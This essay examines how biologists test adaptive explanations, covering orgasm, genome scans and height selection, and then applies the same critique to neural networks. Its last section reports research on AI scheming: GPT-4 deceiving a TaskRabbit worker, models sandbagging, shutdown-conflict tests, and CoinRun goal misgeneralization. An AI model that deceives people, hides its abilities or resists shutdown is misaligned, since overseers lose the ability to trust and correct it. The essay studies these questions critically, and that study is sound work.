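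Evidence can also count against the by-product explanation. In 2011 Brendan Zietsch and Pekka Santtila reported a study of twins and siblings in which the genes that affect how easily women reach orgasm overlapped little with those that affect how quickly men do. They argued that a by-product should show more overlap. Lloyd and two colleagues replied that the study had measured different things in men and women. The by-product explanation also requires only that the sexes share the basic machinery of orgasm, and the genes that build it may vary little between people.

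### A reflex that once released eggs

Mihaela Pavličev and Günter Wagner proposed that female orgasm descends from a reflex that was once useful. Women ovulate on a monthly cycle, but rabbits and some other mammals ovulate in response to mating. *The female orgasm and the homology concept in evolutionary biology* explains that Pavličev and Wagner think orgasm and ovulation were physiologically linked in early mammals and separated later. If so, female orgasm is what remains of an adaptation, and selection on men may have had nothing to do with its origin.

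They and their colleagues tested this in 2019 with fluoxetine, an antidepressant that often makes orgasm difficult for people. They reasoned that if orgasm and the rabbit's reflex share an origin, the drug should also reduce the number of eggs a rabbit releases after mating. According to PBS's *Rabbit study hints at the origins of the female orgasm*, they gave the drug to 12 female rabbits for two weeks and then mated them all with the same male. The treated rabbits released about 30 per cent fewer eggs than untreated ones.

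The drug might have acted directly on the ovaries, so in a second experiment the researchers also gave rabbits a hormone that triggers the release of eggs without a signal from the brain. Cosmos' *Human female orgasm mystery cracked* reports that the drug then caused only a small, statistically insignificant drop. The researchers concluded that the drug acts through the brain.

*A Frank Look at Female Orgasms and Rabbits* (Neuroskeptic, 2019) calls the paper "very weak", and *Rabbit Study May Hint at Origin of Female Orgasm in Humans* (Offord) reports that not everyone thinks the results apply to people. Fluoxetine changes the activity of serotonin, a chemical messenger with many roles in the brain, so it could interfere with two reflexes that have separate origins. The prediction could have failed, which counts in its favour, but its success would not be very surprising even if the hypothesis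 were false. The evidence would be stronger if several drugs with different effects on the brain changed both reflexes in the same way.

Even if Pavličev and Wagner are right about the origin of female orgasm, their hypothesis does not explain why women still have it. The research team calls this the bigger question in Technology Networks' *Researchers Discover a Possible Origin of the Female Orgasm*, but declines to discuss its ideas about the answer until it has evidence. Women may have kept orgasm because selection maintained it in men, as Symons's explanation suggests, or because it acquired a new use. Pavličev and Wagner's ovulation hypothesis is therefore a rival to Symons's account of how female orgasm originated but is compatible with his account of why it survived.

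### Asking what a trait is for

Lloyd thinks many researchers neglected the by-product explanation because of the question they began with. In *Adaptationism and the Logic of Research Questions* (2015), Lloyd argues that someone who asks "What is the function of this trait?" expects an answer of the form "Its function is X". If the first suggestion fails, the researcher looks for another function, and "it has none" seems like a failure to answer. Lloyd would instead ask which evolutionary factors account for the trait, so that selection, shared development, ancestry and drift are all possible answers from the start.

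The philosopher William Bausman replies that Lloyd misdescribes researchers who look for adaptations and condemns their method unfairly. Researchers who ask what a trait is for can still discover that a proposed function is wrong. The zebra research supports this reply. Cooling was a respectable explanation of stripes, but it did badly when researchers tested it. The fly explanation could also have failed if flies had landed on striped coats as often as on plain ones.

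But all five explanations in the 2014 comparison gave stripes a use, so rejecting one of them did not address the possibility that stripes have no function. One of the five would probably have fitted best even if stripes had spread by drift, especially since the researchers chose the best of 12 measures of horseflies. The coat experiments avoid this problem, but they show only what stripes do now, and stripes could deter flies even if they evolved as a by-product.

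Researchers can reasonably ask what a trait is for if they decide in advance what results would count against each explanation and include at least one explanation in which the trait has no function. For zebras, they could ask whether drift alone would produce such large differences in striping between populations, or whether the genes that control stripes also affect another trait that selection favours. Without such evidence, ruling out every known function would not show that stripes are a by-product.

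### Predictions in evolutionary psychology

Evolutionary psychologists, who explain human thought and behaviour partly by the problems our ancestors faced, are accused of telling just-so stories more often than most researchers. Fodor called their explanations "inherently post hoc", meaning that they invent explanations after they know the facts. DeBruine (2009), in *Beyond just-so stories*, answers that evolutionary theories have led to predictions that other researchers would never have thought of. The psychologist Laith Al-Shawaf accepts that a hypothesis may begin as an attempt to explain something already known, but says that it stops being a just-so story when it predicts something new that researchers can check.

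A good example is how people recognise their siblings. Selection should favour helping siblings and avoiding sex with them, but children have no direct way to detect shared genes. In 2007 Debra Lieberman, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides proposed that the mind relies on two cues. An older child can see its mother caring for a newborn, but a younger child cannot have seen this with an older sibling, so it has to rely on how long they live together. Years together should therefore matter a great deal to younger siblings, but much less to older ones who saw their mother with the baby.

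A simpler theory, that people grow attached to anyone they live with, predicts that the years spent living together matter equally to both. Among about 600 people, the results matched the more complicated prediction, both for how much people helped a sibling and how disgusted they felt at the idea of sex with one. A later study of helping found a similar pattern in several countries. This is strong evidence about which cues people use, but weaker evidence that selection built a special system for using them, because an older child who watches its mother nurse a baby might simply learn that the baby is family.

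Another prediction did much worse. In 1999 Ian Penton-Voak and colleagues reported that women prefer more masculine faces around the time of ovulation. The proposed explanation was that masculine men have better genes but make less reliable partners, so a woman gains most from choosing them when she can conceive. Researchers probably wouldn't have looked for this effect without thinking about evolution, and several early studies seemed to confirm it. But in 2018 Benedict Jones, DeBruine and colleagues reported that they had tested 584 women repeatedly, measured their hormones, and found no compelling evidence for the effect.

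The hypothesis about faces was therefore testable, and DeBruine, who had defended the field against the charge of telling just-so stories, helped to test it. *Evolutionary Psychology Hypotheses Are Testable and Falsifiable* (Costello, Sedlacek and colleagues, 2026) is right that particular hypotheses in the field can fail. But a new prediction protects against storytelling only if researchers test it strictly. The early studies of faces were smaller, and they defined the fertile days in different ways, which gave researchers more chances to find an effect.

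Researchers also have to accept when a hypothesis fails. In *Two Cheers For Falsification*, McCullough says that he and his fellow evolutionary psychologists are not as good at this as they should be, and he thinks this is partly because they are so confident in the theory of natural selection. That confidence is justified for the theory as a whole, but it gives little support to a particular claim about faces. If someone now proposes that ovulation changes women's preferences for voices or bodies instead, that claim will need its own evidence.

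## Telling selection from chance in DNA

Biologists can rarely work out what a trait, such as a zebra's stripes, would look like without selection. The drift test on the human jaw, for example, needed a reconstructed ancestor and assumptions about ancient population sizes. The problem is easier with DNA because some mutations have little or no effect on the organism, so their spread shows roughly what mutation and drift do on their own. Researchers can use these mutations as a null model and check whether others in the same genome behave differently.

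Because of the way the genetic code works, many mutations are silent, meaning they don't change the protein a gene encodes. A cell reads a gene three DNA letters at a time, and each triplet specifies one of the amino acids that make up a protein. GGA and GGC both specify glycine, so a mutation from one to the other is silent. A mutation from GGA to GAA replaces glycine with a different amino acid and changes the protein.

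### The alcohol gene of fruit flies

McDonald and Kreitman (1991), in *Adaptive protein evolution at the Adh locus in Drosophila*, used silent mutations to look for selection on *Adh*, a gene for an enzyme that breaks down alcohol. They compared the gene in three closely related species of fruit fly and counted the sites that differed between species but not within them, and the sites that varied among flies of the same species.

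Every difference between species began as a variant within one. If neither silent nor protein-changing mutations affect fitness, both kinds have the same chance of fixation, so the ratio of one to the other should be the same between species as within them. Very harmful mutations do not upset this prediction, because selection removes them too quickly for them to appear in either count. A genetics textbook from Macmillan gives the results:

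| Type of change | Differences between species | Variants within species |
|---|---|---|
| Protein-changing | 7 | 2 |
| Silent | 17 | 42 |

Within species there was one protein-changing variant for every 21 silent ones. At that ratio, 17 silent differences between species should come with about 0.8 protein-changing differences, but there were seven. If selection caused the excess of 6.2, its share of the protein changes is

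1 − (17 × 2)/(7 × 42) = 0.88.

If the two ratios were really the same, an excess this large would arise by chance only about 0.7 per cent of the time.

The test has an advantage over many others because the two kinds of mutation lie side by side in the same gene, so anything that speeds up or slows down the whole gene's evolution should affect both. But the estimate of 88 per cent depends heavily on a count of only two protein-changing variants within species, and it assumes that mutations are neutral, strongly harmful or helpful.

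Slightly harmful mutations can hide selection. They may survive in a population long enough to appear among the variants within species, but they seldom reach fixation. Four more protein-changing variants of this kind in the flies would have lowered the estimate to 65 per cent, even though selection had driven just as many changes between species. Because many rare variants are slightly harmful, researchers often leave them out.

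A change in population size can cause the opposite error. By Kimura's formula, a mutation that lowers fitness by 0.01 per cent per copy is 81 per cent as likely as a neutral one to reach fixation in a population of 1,000, but has practically no chance in a population of 100,000. A species that was rare for a long time and then became common could therefore have many slightly harmful protein changes that were fixed while it was rare, but few among its present variants. The surplus of fixed changes would look like adaptation in the test.

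A test can correctly detect selection on a gene without showing what advantage the changes gave. Fruit flies feed on rotting fruit, which contains alcohol, and *Drosophila melanogaster* tolerates alcohol better than its close relatives. The popular explanation for the changes in its *Adh* gene was therefore that they helped the fly cope with alcohol. In 2017 Mohammad Siddiq, Joseph Thornton and colleagues tested this by reconstructing the ancestral gene and putting it into living flies. The changes had not made the enzyme better at breaking down alcohol, and flies with the modern version tolerated alcohol no better than flies with the ancestral one. Selection may still have acted on the gene, but the popular explanation was wrong.

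### Adaptive stories from data without selection

Biologists also search whole genomes for selection without choosing a gene first. In a selective sweep, a helpful mutation spreads quickly along with the DNA around it, which leaves a stretch of chromosome with unusually little variation. But a population that shrinks and then recovers can acquire similar stretches by chance.

A scan of this kind usually produces a list of genes, and researchers then look up what the genes do. If a list from flies that have moved to a colder continent includes genes for surviving cold, the list seems more believable. In *A Critical Assessment of Storytelling* (2012), Pavlidis, Jensen and colleagues tested how strongly such a match supports selection by scanning data that they knew selection had not affected.

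Pavlidis and colleagues simulated 100 data sets, each with 40 copies of the fruit fly's X chromosome. The simulated population had a history estimated from Dutch flies, including a recent crash in numbers, but no mutation affected fitness. They used a popular program to score 10,000 points along the chromosome for signs of a sweep, and kept the top 0.5 per cent. They then laid a map of the real fly's genes over the simulated chromosome and listed the genes at or near those points, an average of 43 per data set. Finally, they checked whether any biological function was significantly more common among the listed genes than among the chromosome's genes in general.

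At least one function was over-represented in 77 of the 100 data sets, and 16 had more than ten. The average was 5.2. A scan of real flies from North Carolina, analysed in the same way, found nine. Pavlidis and colleagues concluded that a count like this could not show whether the real flies had evolved under selection.

The check itself was part of the problem, since 34 per cent of random lists of 50 genes also had an over-represented function. The high-scoring points also tended to cluster, and neighbouring genes often do related jobs. With another method, whose high scores were spread more evenly, 83 data sets still gave a positive result. The researchers suspected that long genes were more likely to contain a high-scoring point, which would favour functions involving many long genes.

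They then searched the scientific literature for reasons why selection might have favoured the three highest-scoring genes from the first data set when flies spread from Africa to Europe, and easily found some. One gene becomes less active when flies starve and also responds to light, so it might have helped them cope with European food and daylight. Another affects the wings and interacts with two genes that earlier studies had linked to selection outside Africa. The third is involved in immunity, so it might have helped flies resist new diseases in Europe. Each of these facts about the genes came from real research, but the genes had scored highly by chance in a simulation.

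Such a match is weak evidence for selection. Even if every population that had undergone selection yielded an over-represented function, finding one would give a likelihood ratio of only 1.3 to one in favour of selection, because 77 per cent of these populations without selection yielded one too. A scan that keeps the top 0.5 per cent of points will also always produce candidates, even if no selection has occurred. A fairer test would be to name the expected genes before the scan and simulate how often they turn up without selection.

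The null model can also lead researchers to miss selection. Selection on one mutation changes the frequency of nearby mutations, so a stretch of DNA with no function may not have evolved by mutation and drift alone. Hahn (2008), in *Toward a Selection Theory of Molecular Evolution*, argued that biologists had relied on neutral models for too long and needed a theory that gave selection a central place. If selection has affected most of the genome, comparing one part with the average of the rest will miss some of that selection.

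In 2012 the ENCODE project, a large collaboration that catalogued activity across the human genome, announced that about 80 per cent of the genome was functional. ENCODE counted a stretch of DNA as functional if, for example, a cell copied it into RNA or a protein attached to it. Dan Graur and other critics objected that such things can happen without benefiting the organism, just as a heart makes a noise. If a stretch of DNA matters, selection should remove many of the mutations that damage it. In 2014 Chris Rands and colleagues estimated from comparisons between mammals that this happens in only about 8 per cent of the human genome, though their method can miss DNA that is useful only as a spacer, whose exact letters do not matter. ENCODE's figure was an estimate of how much of the genome is active now, by a very generous standard, but many people took it for an estimate of how much selection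 had preserved. Sean Eddy proposed supplying the missing null model by putting random DNA into a cell and measuring how much of it would count as functional by ENCODE's methods.

### How selection for height nearly disappeared

Northern Europeans are on average taller than southern Europeans. From 2012 onwards, several research groups reported that selection was partly responsible. Thousands of genetic variants influence height, each very slightly, and the variants associated with being tall were more common in the north. Drift should make some of them more common in the north and others in the south, so a consistent trend looked like strong evidence of selection.

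Most of these studies took their estimates of each variant's effect from the GIANT consortium, which had combined 79 studies of about 253,000 people. Two teams later repeated the analysis with data from the UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical data on about half a million residents of Britain. Berg, Harpak and colleagues (2019), in *Reduced signal for polygenic adaptation of height in UK Biobank*, found that the evidence of selection became much weaker or vanished. Sohail, Maier and colleagues (2019), in *Polygenic adaptation on height is overestimated due to uncorrected stratification*, found the same.

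The cause was a small error in the GIANT estimates. If northerners are taller partly because of their diet, any variant that happens to be common in the north will be more common among tall people, even if it has no effect on height. Researchers try to correct for ancestry, but many of GIANT's component studies were small, which made the correction harder. Berg and colleagues confirmed that variants more common in Britain than in Tuscany tended to appear more favourable to height in GIANT than in the UK Biobank.

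Such errors are tiny for any one variant, but they all point the same way. Let d be the difference in a variant's frequency between north and south, and b its true effect on height. If the error is proportional to d, the estimated effect is b + kd, where k is a constant. People carry two copies of each gene, so the variant adds

2d(b + kd) = 2bd + 2kd²

to the predicted difference in height. Without selection, the first term is positive for some variants and negative for others, and mostly cancels out. The second has the same sign for every variant, because d² can't be negative.

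In an invented example, 1,700 variants, about the number each team used, differ in frequency by five percentage points between north and south. Each has a true effect of 0.02 standard deviations of height, estimated with an error of 0.001. Drift would typically produce a predicted height difference of about 0.08 standard deviations. The errors would add 0.17, although each is a twentieth of the true effect.

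A very small p-value can rule out chance, but not a bias shared by thousands of variants. One of the earlier methods looked for variants that had spread recently in Britain by measuring how many rare mutations had built up around them. Using the GIANT estimates, Sohail and colleagues found a correlation of 0.078 between this measure and the strength of a variant's association with height, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁵. With the UK Biobank estimates, the correlation was close to zero and no longer significant.

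The original researchers had tried to guard against this danger. Siblings have the same ancestry, so comparing them should show a variant's effect without confusing it with differences between north and south. An analysis of about 17,500 sibling pairs had seemed to confirm selection for height. But a computing error had let differences in ancestry back into its published estimates, and the signal disappeared when the error was corrected. Many of the other confirmations had used GIANT, so, like Felsenstein's hundred nearly identical species, they weren't independent evidence.

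Berg and colleagues concluded that selection for height "now lacks any strong support", but some weaker evidence remained. Sohail and colleagues found a small signal among the variants most reliably linked to height, though they were cautious about it. *Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects* (2022) used a new comparison of siblings and found a correlation of 0.012, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.003 to 0.020. Selection may therefore have favoured taller people in Britain over the past 2,000 years, but this correlation is less than a sixth of the one found using GIANT data.

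### What ancient DNA adds

DNA from old bones lets researchers follow a variant's frequency through time instead of inferring its past from living people. But populations also move and mix, so a variant can become common in a region because its carriers arrived there. *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians* (2024) attributes the difference in height between northern and southern Europe to northerners' greater ancestry from herders who spread from the Eurasian steppe about 5,000 years ago, not to selection. That explains why the two regions differ today, but not why the herders carried more of the variants associated with height.

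Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, studied 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the Near East. They tested whether the date at which a person lived helped to predict that person's genetic variants after accounting for how closely everyone was related. For height, a simple comparison of genetic scores with dates gave a trend with a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁵⁸. After the correction for relatedness, the p-value was 0.21, far from significant.

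The same method found selection elsewhere in the genome, at 479 places. One of the clearest trends was towards lighter skin. The study also checked 38 places where earlier research had reported selection and confirmed only 18, mostly because the earlier work had not fully allowed for the mixing of populations. *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA* (Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson, 2026) reports just 31 signals of selection, but its data came from 7,244 people spread across five regions of the world, so there was less data for each region.

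Both pluralists and adaptationists can find support in these results. Selection changed many more human genes in the past 10,000 years than earlier scans had detected, but the most famous example of selection on a trait influenced by many genes resulted largely from a statistical error.

Even when it is clear that selection favoured a variant, the reason can remain uncertain. A variant of the gene *CCR5* protects people with two copies against HIV. Researchers once dated its rise to the Middle Ages and suggested that it had spread because it protected people from the Black Death. Akbari and colleagues found that selection favoured it long before the Black Death, between about 6,000 and 2,000 years ago, when its frequency rose from roughly 2 to 8 per cent. They note that plague was already present in the region by then, so either plague or another disease may have been the cause.

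Akbari and colleagues also found that variants associated with body fat today became rarer. They suggest that stored fat helped hunter-gatherers survive shortages and became harmful once people farmed. Skeletons show that early farmers often went hungry, which seems to count against this idea, but Akbari and colleagues reply that famines may have been too infrequent for extra fat to help. They may be right, but without evidence of how often famines occurred, their reply is the kind of rescue of an adaptive story that Gould and Lewontin criticized. Akbari and colleagues also warn that the variants' effects in modern industrial societies may differ from those that mattered in the past.

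### Linking a gene, a trait and survival

In 2011 the biologists Rowan Barrett and Hopi Hoekstra warned that geneticists were repeating the mistakes Gould and Lewontin had described. Researchers often called a variant adaptive because it affected a trait that looked useful, or because the DNA around it showed signs of selection. Barrett and Hoekstra wanted evidence that the variant changes the trait and that the changed trait improves survival or reproduction. Ideally, researchers would also identify the cause of the selection, such as a predator.

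Sticklebacks show why both links need testing. These small fish usually have 30 or more bony plates along their sides in the sea, but fewer than ten in fresh water. A variant of the gene *Eda* causes most of the difference. When researchers moved sea fish into four freshwater ponds, they expected the variant for fewer plates to become more common. It first became rarer among young fish that had not yet grown plates, then more common once the plates had grown. Selection on plates could not have caused the early decline, so *Eda* or a gene close to it must also affect survival in some other way, which a study of the plates alone would have missed.

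The evidence is more complete for deer mice in Nebraska. Mice on the pale soil of the Sand Hills have paler coats than mice on the darker soil nearby, and in experiments owls attacked conspicuous mice more often than mice that matched the ground. By 2011 geneticists had linked the pale coat to mutations in a pigment gene called *Agouti* and found signs of recent selection in the DNA around them. But selection might have favoured some other effect of *Agouti*.

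Barrett, Hoekstra and colleagues published the missing experiments in 2019. They released wild mice of both colours into fenced enclosures on pale and dark soil, where birds could hunt them, and recorded which ones survived. Mice that matched the soil survived more often, and on dark soil carriers of one *Agouti* mutation survived less often. The researchers also put the mutated gene into laboratory mice, and it made their fur paler, so the mutation itself was responsible, not a neighbouring one. The enclosure experiment measured only present-day selection, but the DNA of wild mice provided separate evidence that selection had acted on the same gene in the past.

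## The same criticism applied to trained neural networks

A neural network is a computer program that uses adjustable numbers called weights to turn an input, such as a sentence, into an output. A large network has billions of weights, which start out random. Training tests the network on small batches of examples and, after each one, adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. For a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, the score at first measures how well the model predicts the next word of a text. Engineers choose the examples and the scoring method, but nobody writes in the goals that the finished network appears to have.

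People often explain trained neural networks by attributing goals to them, saying that a program wants to win a game or that a chatbot is trying to please its user. These explanations can help predict what a system will do. But an observer who has already seen the behaviour can nearly always think of a goal that fits it, and of another if the first one fails.

The computer scientist Naomi Saphra directly compares this problem with the one in evolutionary biology, and writes about just-so stories and spandrels. Other researchers have reached similar conclusions without relying on the debate about adaptationism, drawing on brain scanning, the mathematics of cause and effect, and the history of ape-language research.

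### Explaining a finished network

In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), Saphra criticised researchers who examine only the finished network and assume that it depends on the striking patterns they find inside. Saphra pointed out that such a pattern might instead be vestigial, like the human tailbone, because the network needed it early in training but later stopped using it. It might also be a side effect of training that never had a use.

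She gave an example in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025). Networks that classify images often contain neurons (single units) that respond strongly to only one kind of picture, such as those of cats. Networks performed better when researchers prevented these neurons from forming during training, even though the neurons look essential. Switching off a neuron in a finished network is a less reliable test of whether the network needs it, because other parts may have come to depend on it in ways that have little to do with cats.

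Saphra's remedy is to repeat the analysis on copies of the network saved during training, which she once had to do herself. She and her colleagues trained text classifiers many times from different random starting points, and the resulting networks fell into clusters that handled unfamiliar examples differently. They suspected that networks could get trapped in one cluster during training, but the worse cluster might have been only an early stage that the slower networks had not yet left. The saved copies showed that networks near the centre of either cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, which supported their suspicion. Some other networks moved to the better cluster.

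In *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, Saphra takes a model for this work from ornithology. The tawny-flanked prinia, an African bird, lays eggs with swirls and speckles that differ from female to female. European scientists assumed that the markings were camouflage. The naturalist Charles Swynnerton proposed that they help a prinia tell her own eggs from those of the cuckoo finch, which lays in other birds' nests. Several kinds of evidence now support Swynnerton. For instance, when birds with such eggs spread to islands without these parasites, their eggs lose the markings over generations.

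Saphra and her colleagues looked for similarly varied evidence about a structure in language models that links grammatically related words, such as a verb and its subject. Two studies in 2019 had described this structure, and one found that removing it did more damage than removing other parts. But when Saphra's group compared 25 finished models, those with more of the structure were not significantly better at grammar. The group then recorded new training runs, in which the structure appeared abruptly after about 20,000 steps and grammar improved immediately afterwards. When they suppressed the structure throughout training, grammar stayed poor, and when they encouraged it, both the structure and the grammar appeared sooner.

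The comparison of finished models was therefore misleading, perhaps because the 25 models differed too little. Suppressing the structure might also have damaged something else that grammar depends on, just as one gene can affect several traits. But such damage would not explain why encouraging the structure made grammar improve earlier.

### Plausible findings in random networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it can serve as a null model. If a method finds equally convincing "learned concepts" there, its findings in a trained network are poor evidence of learning.

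*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 neuroscience experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal seemed related to the people's emotions. The analysis tested so many places that some matched by chance, and it did not correct for this.

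Méloux and colleagues tested a common way of finding out what a network represents. They took BERT, an older language model, and trained a simple classifier, or probe, to tell from BERT's internal activity whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing. The researchers then did the same with 20 copies of BERT that had random weights, and the probes on the trained model did not do significantly better than these at any layer. A random network still passes on some information about the words it receives, and a probe may be able to classify a sentence from a single word such as "awful".

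The test is a strict one. If k of the 20 random networks do at least as well as the trained one, then

p = (1 + k)/21.

A trained network that beats all 20 random networks gets a p-value of 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If one random network matches it, the p-value is 0.095. BERT's failure is therefore weak evidence that it had learned nothing about sentiment, and its advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers. Its middle layers passed a second test, on nouns, verbs and other parts of speech.

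Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, examined a more elaborate method that uses a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that breaks down the activity of the network being studied into many "features", only a few of which are active at once. A language model describes what each feature responds to, and the description scores well if a language model can use it to pick out the text that activates the feature. They compared trained and random language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and in many cases the scores were similar.

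Features from random networks tended to respond to a single word, such as "small", which made them easy to describe correctly. Features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of words, but the score did not measure this difference. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude only that a high average score does not show that autoencoders have found something real in trained networks. They do not claim that autoencoders find nothing real there.

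Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder rather than the language model. Autoencoders with parts fixed at random values, or kept close to them, scored up to 0.87 for how easy their features were to interpret, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. The researchers also created synthetic data whose true features they knew. In the more realistic of two versions, three of the four autoencoder designs found only 7 to 9 per cent of these features, although they reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. An autoencoder's features, like the gene lists from simulated flies that had never undergone selection, can make sense to a reader and still be wrong.

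### Talking apes and scheming machines

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute criticise research on whether AI systems engage in scheming, which they define as "covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals". They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan for the first time, signed "water bird". Stories like this persuaded many people that apes could form new phrases, but nobody had counted how often Washoe combined signs in ways that made no sense. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later documented every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" consisted of repeated requests for an orange,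 and Terrace proposed that Nim kept signing until he got what he wanted.

Summerfield and colleagues think that much of the research on scheming also relies on anecdotes. One widely repeated story is that OpenAI's GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA. People who tell it often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and used the site for the model.

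Summerfield and colleagues also complain that many studies lack controls and do not state a null hypothesis. In one experiment, researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models did. The researchers presented this as a warning that models might hide their abilities, but models that follow instructions would be expected to do the same. Other experiments give a model conflicting instructions, such as to finish a task at all costs and to let itself be shut down. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing a similar conflict on a harmless subject, such as which dessert to recommend. If the model wavers just as often about desserts, its wavering about shutdown is not evidence that it wants to survive.

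They do not claim that scheming is impossible or unlikely in future models, and they praise some experiments for their good controls. They also warn that researchers who worry about AI may be too ready to see scheming. The opposite bias is also possible, because a company that sells a model has reason to prefer an innocent explanation.

One reply is that a rare act can matter even if nobody knows its cause. Suppose an AI system wrongly deletes files in one of every 100,000 tasks. If companies give it a million tasks a day, it will do this about ten times daily, whether it has a hidden goal, misreads its instructions or imitates a story from its training data. One well-documented case is enough to show that such an act is possible.

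Summerfield and colleagues answer that nobody can judge the risk without knowing how often the act happens and in what circumstances. A tennis player who wrongly calls one ball out may be cheating or mistaken, and only a pattern of calls would show which. They are right, but measuring rare acts takes many trials. If a harmful act never occurs in 300 independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent.

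The right remedy also depends on the cause. Clearer instructions should help if a system misread the original ones, but not if it has a hidden goal and behaves well only during tests. A developer could reasonably take precautions against a hidden goal that is only 5 per cent likely, but should not report it as an established fact.

### Goals and beliefs that behaviour cannot reveal

In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues described an AI agent trained to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent earned a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. It became good at this and seemed to be seeking the coin. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level.

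During training, an agent that sought the coin and one that sought the end of the level would have behaved the same way, so watching them longer would not have helped tell them apart. The frog that snaps at both flies and pellets poses the same problem. The agent's behavior after the coin was moved was strong evidence that it was not seeking the coin, but did not establish exactly what it was seeking instead. It might have been heading for the wall at the end or just moving right whenever it could, and telling these apart would require testing it on other new levels.

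The reward cannot explain why the agent learned one habit and not the other, because both earned the same amount. The agent probably learned that habit because this kind of network learns it more easily, which would be similar to a developmental constraint.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves that behaviour can leave an agent's future choices uncertain even if an observer knows its goal. The proof assumes that the agent correctly learned the effects of its actions in training and always chooses what it believes is best. In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and doctors then want to use it for patients who also take a drug that improves blood pressure. Two sets of beliefs about how the treatments work fit everything the AI saw in training but lead to opposite choices for the new patients.

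| Patients | A succeeds | B succeeds | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In training, under either set of beliefs | 40% | 60% | B |
| With the new drug, under the first set | 20% | 80% | B |
| With the new drug, under the second set | 80% | 40% | A |

The uncertainty comes from patients whose blood pressure the drug would change. In training, 40 per cent of patients already had the improved blood pressure, and among them B always succeeded and A succeeded half the time. The training data do not show what either treatment would do for the other 60 per cent if their blood pressure improved. In the case least favourable to B, A would succeed for all of them and B for none. The AI might therefore believe that B's advantage is as low as

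0.4 × (1 − 0.5) − 0.6 = −0.4,

so an observer cannot rule out that it will choose A. If 80 per cent of the training patients had already had the improved blood pressure, the lowest possible advantage would be 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.2, and the observer could be sure that it would choose B.

Bellot and colleagues also proved that if the AI knows only that some condition has changed, but not how, its past behaviour does not rule out any choice. Observing it in more environments can narrow the possibilities, but they widen again if the AI pursues something that only resembles the intended goal. In the original example, if the AI's own measure agrees at least 90 per cent of the time when a treatment succeeds, B's lowest possible advantage falls from −0.4 to −0.64.

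These results allow for every set of beliefs that fits the data, however strange. A set that an observer cannot rule out may still be very improbable, and evidence from inside the network might exclude it.

### Whether goals are in the eye of the beholder

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) go further and argue that nobody can measure objectively whether a system has a goal. They criticise a definition on which a mouse has the goal of reaching cheese to the extent that this goal predicts its movements. In a maze without cheese, no path leads to cheese, so wandering at random looks the same as seeking it. Even a mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese or simply to stop being hungry. They think a measurement of goal-directedness shows only how well an observer's model fits the mouse.

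Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that researchers can find a system's goals by looking inside it. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that so many different sets of weights can achieve the same goal that the goal leaves no recognisable pattern in them.

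Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the classifiers may have been unsuited to the problem, though they think the failure has a deeper cause. Running the small networks on examples of both tasks might well have shown which task each had learned. The mouse's goal is also easier to determine than they suggest. An experimenter can swap the cheese for another food, or feed the mouse beforehand, and see whether it still runs to the same place, and the result does not depend on who is watching. Some differences between goals may never affect behaviour, but this does not make every goal a matter of opinion. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to treating measures of goal-directedness as useful tools, provided researchers make their assumptions clear.

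Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, take a more moderate view. They attribute a belief to a system to the extent that doing so predicts its behaviour, and accept that there may be no fact about the belief's exact content. If a dog whines at the door as though it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden, it may be deceiving its owner or may just have learned that whining opens the door. They suggest seeing what the dog does when its owner is clearly sceptical, because a dog that keeps whining anyway has probably learned a habit.

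This kind of reasoning is easier with animals because people know roughly what animals want, such as food, safety and mates. An observer who knows what an animal wants and sees what it does can often work out what it believes. With a language model, both the goals and the beliefs are uncertain. The beliefs also change easily with the wording of a request, and a model may treat a description of a situation as a cue to role-play.

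### How far training resembles evolution

Saphra wrote in The Gradient that training "is not literally biological evolution". Ordinary training adjusts a single network, which leaves no offspring. Each adjustment is calculated to improve the network's score, whereas mutations arise whether or not they would be useful. Fisher's and Kimura's formulas for the fate of a mutation therefore do not apply. Calling part of a network an adaptation can only mean that training built or kept it because it improved the score. Training has no genetic drift, though chance still affects it through the random starting weights and the order of the examples.

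Language models also learn from human writing, which contains many descriptions of lies and plots. A model that deceives someone may be imitating that writing, even if deception never improved its score in later training. Researchers therefore have to consider imitation, role play and obedience to instructions as rival explanations, which biologists rarely have to do when explaining the shape of a shell.

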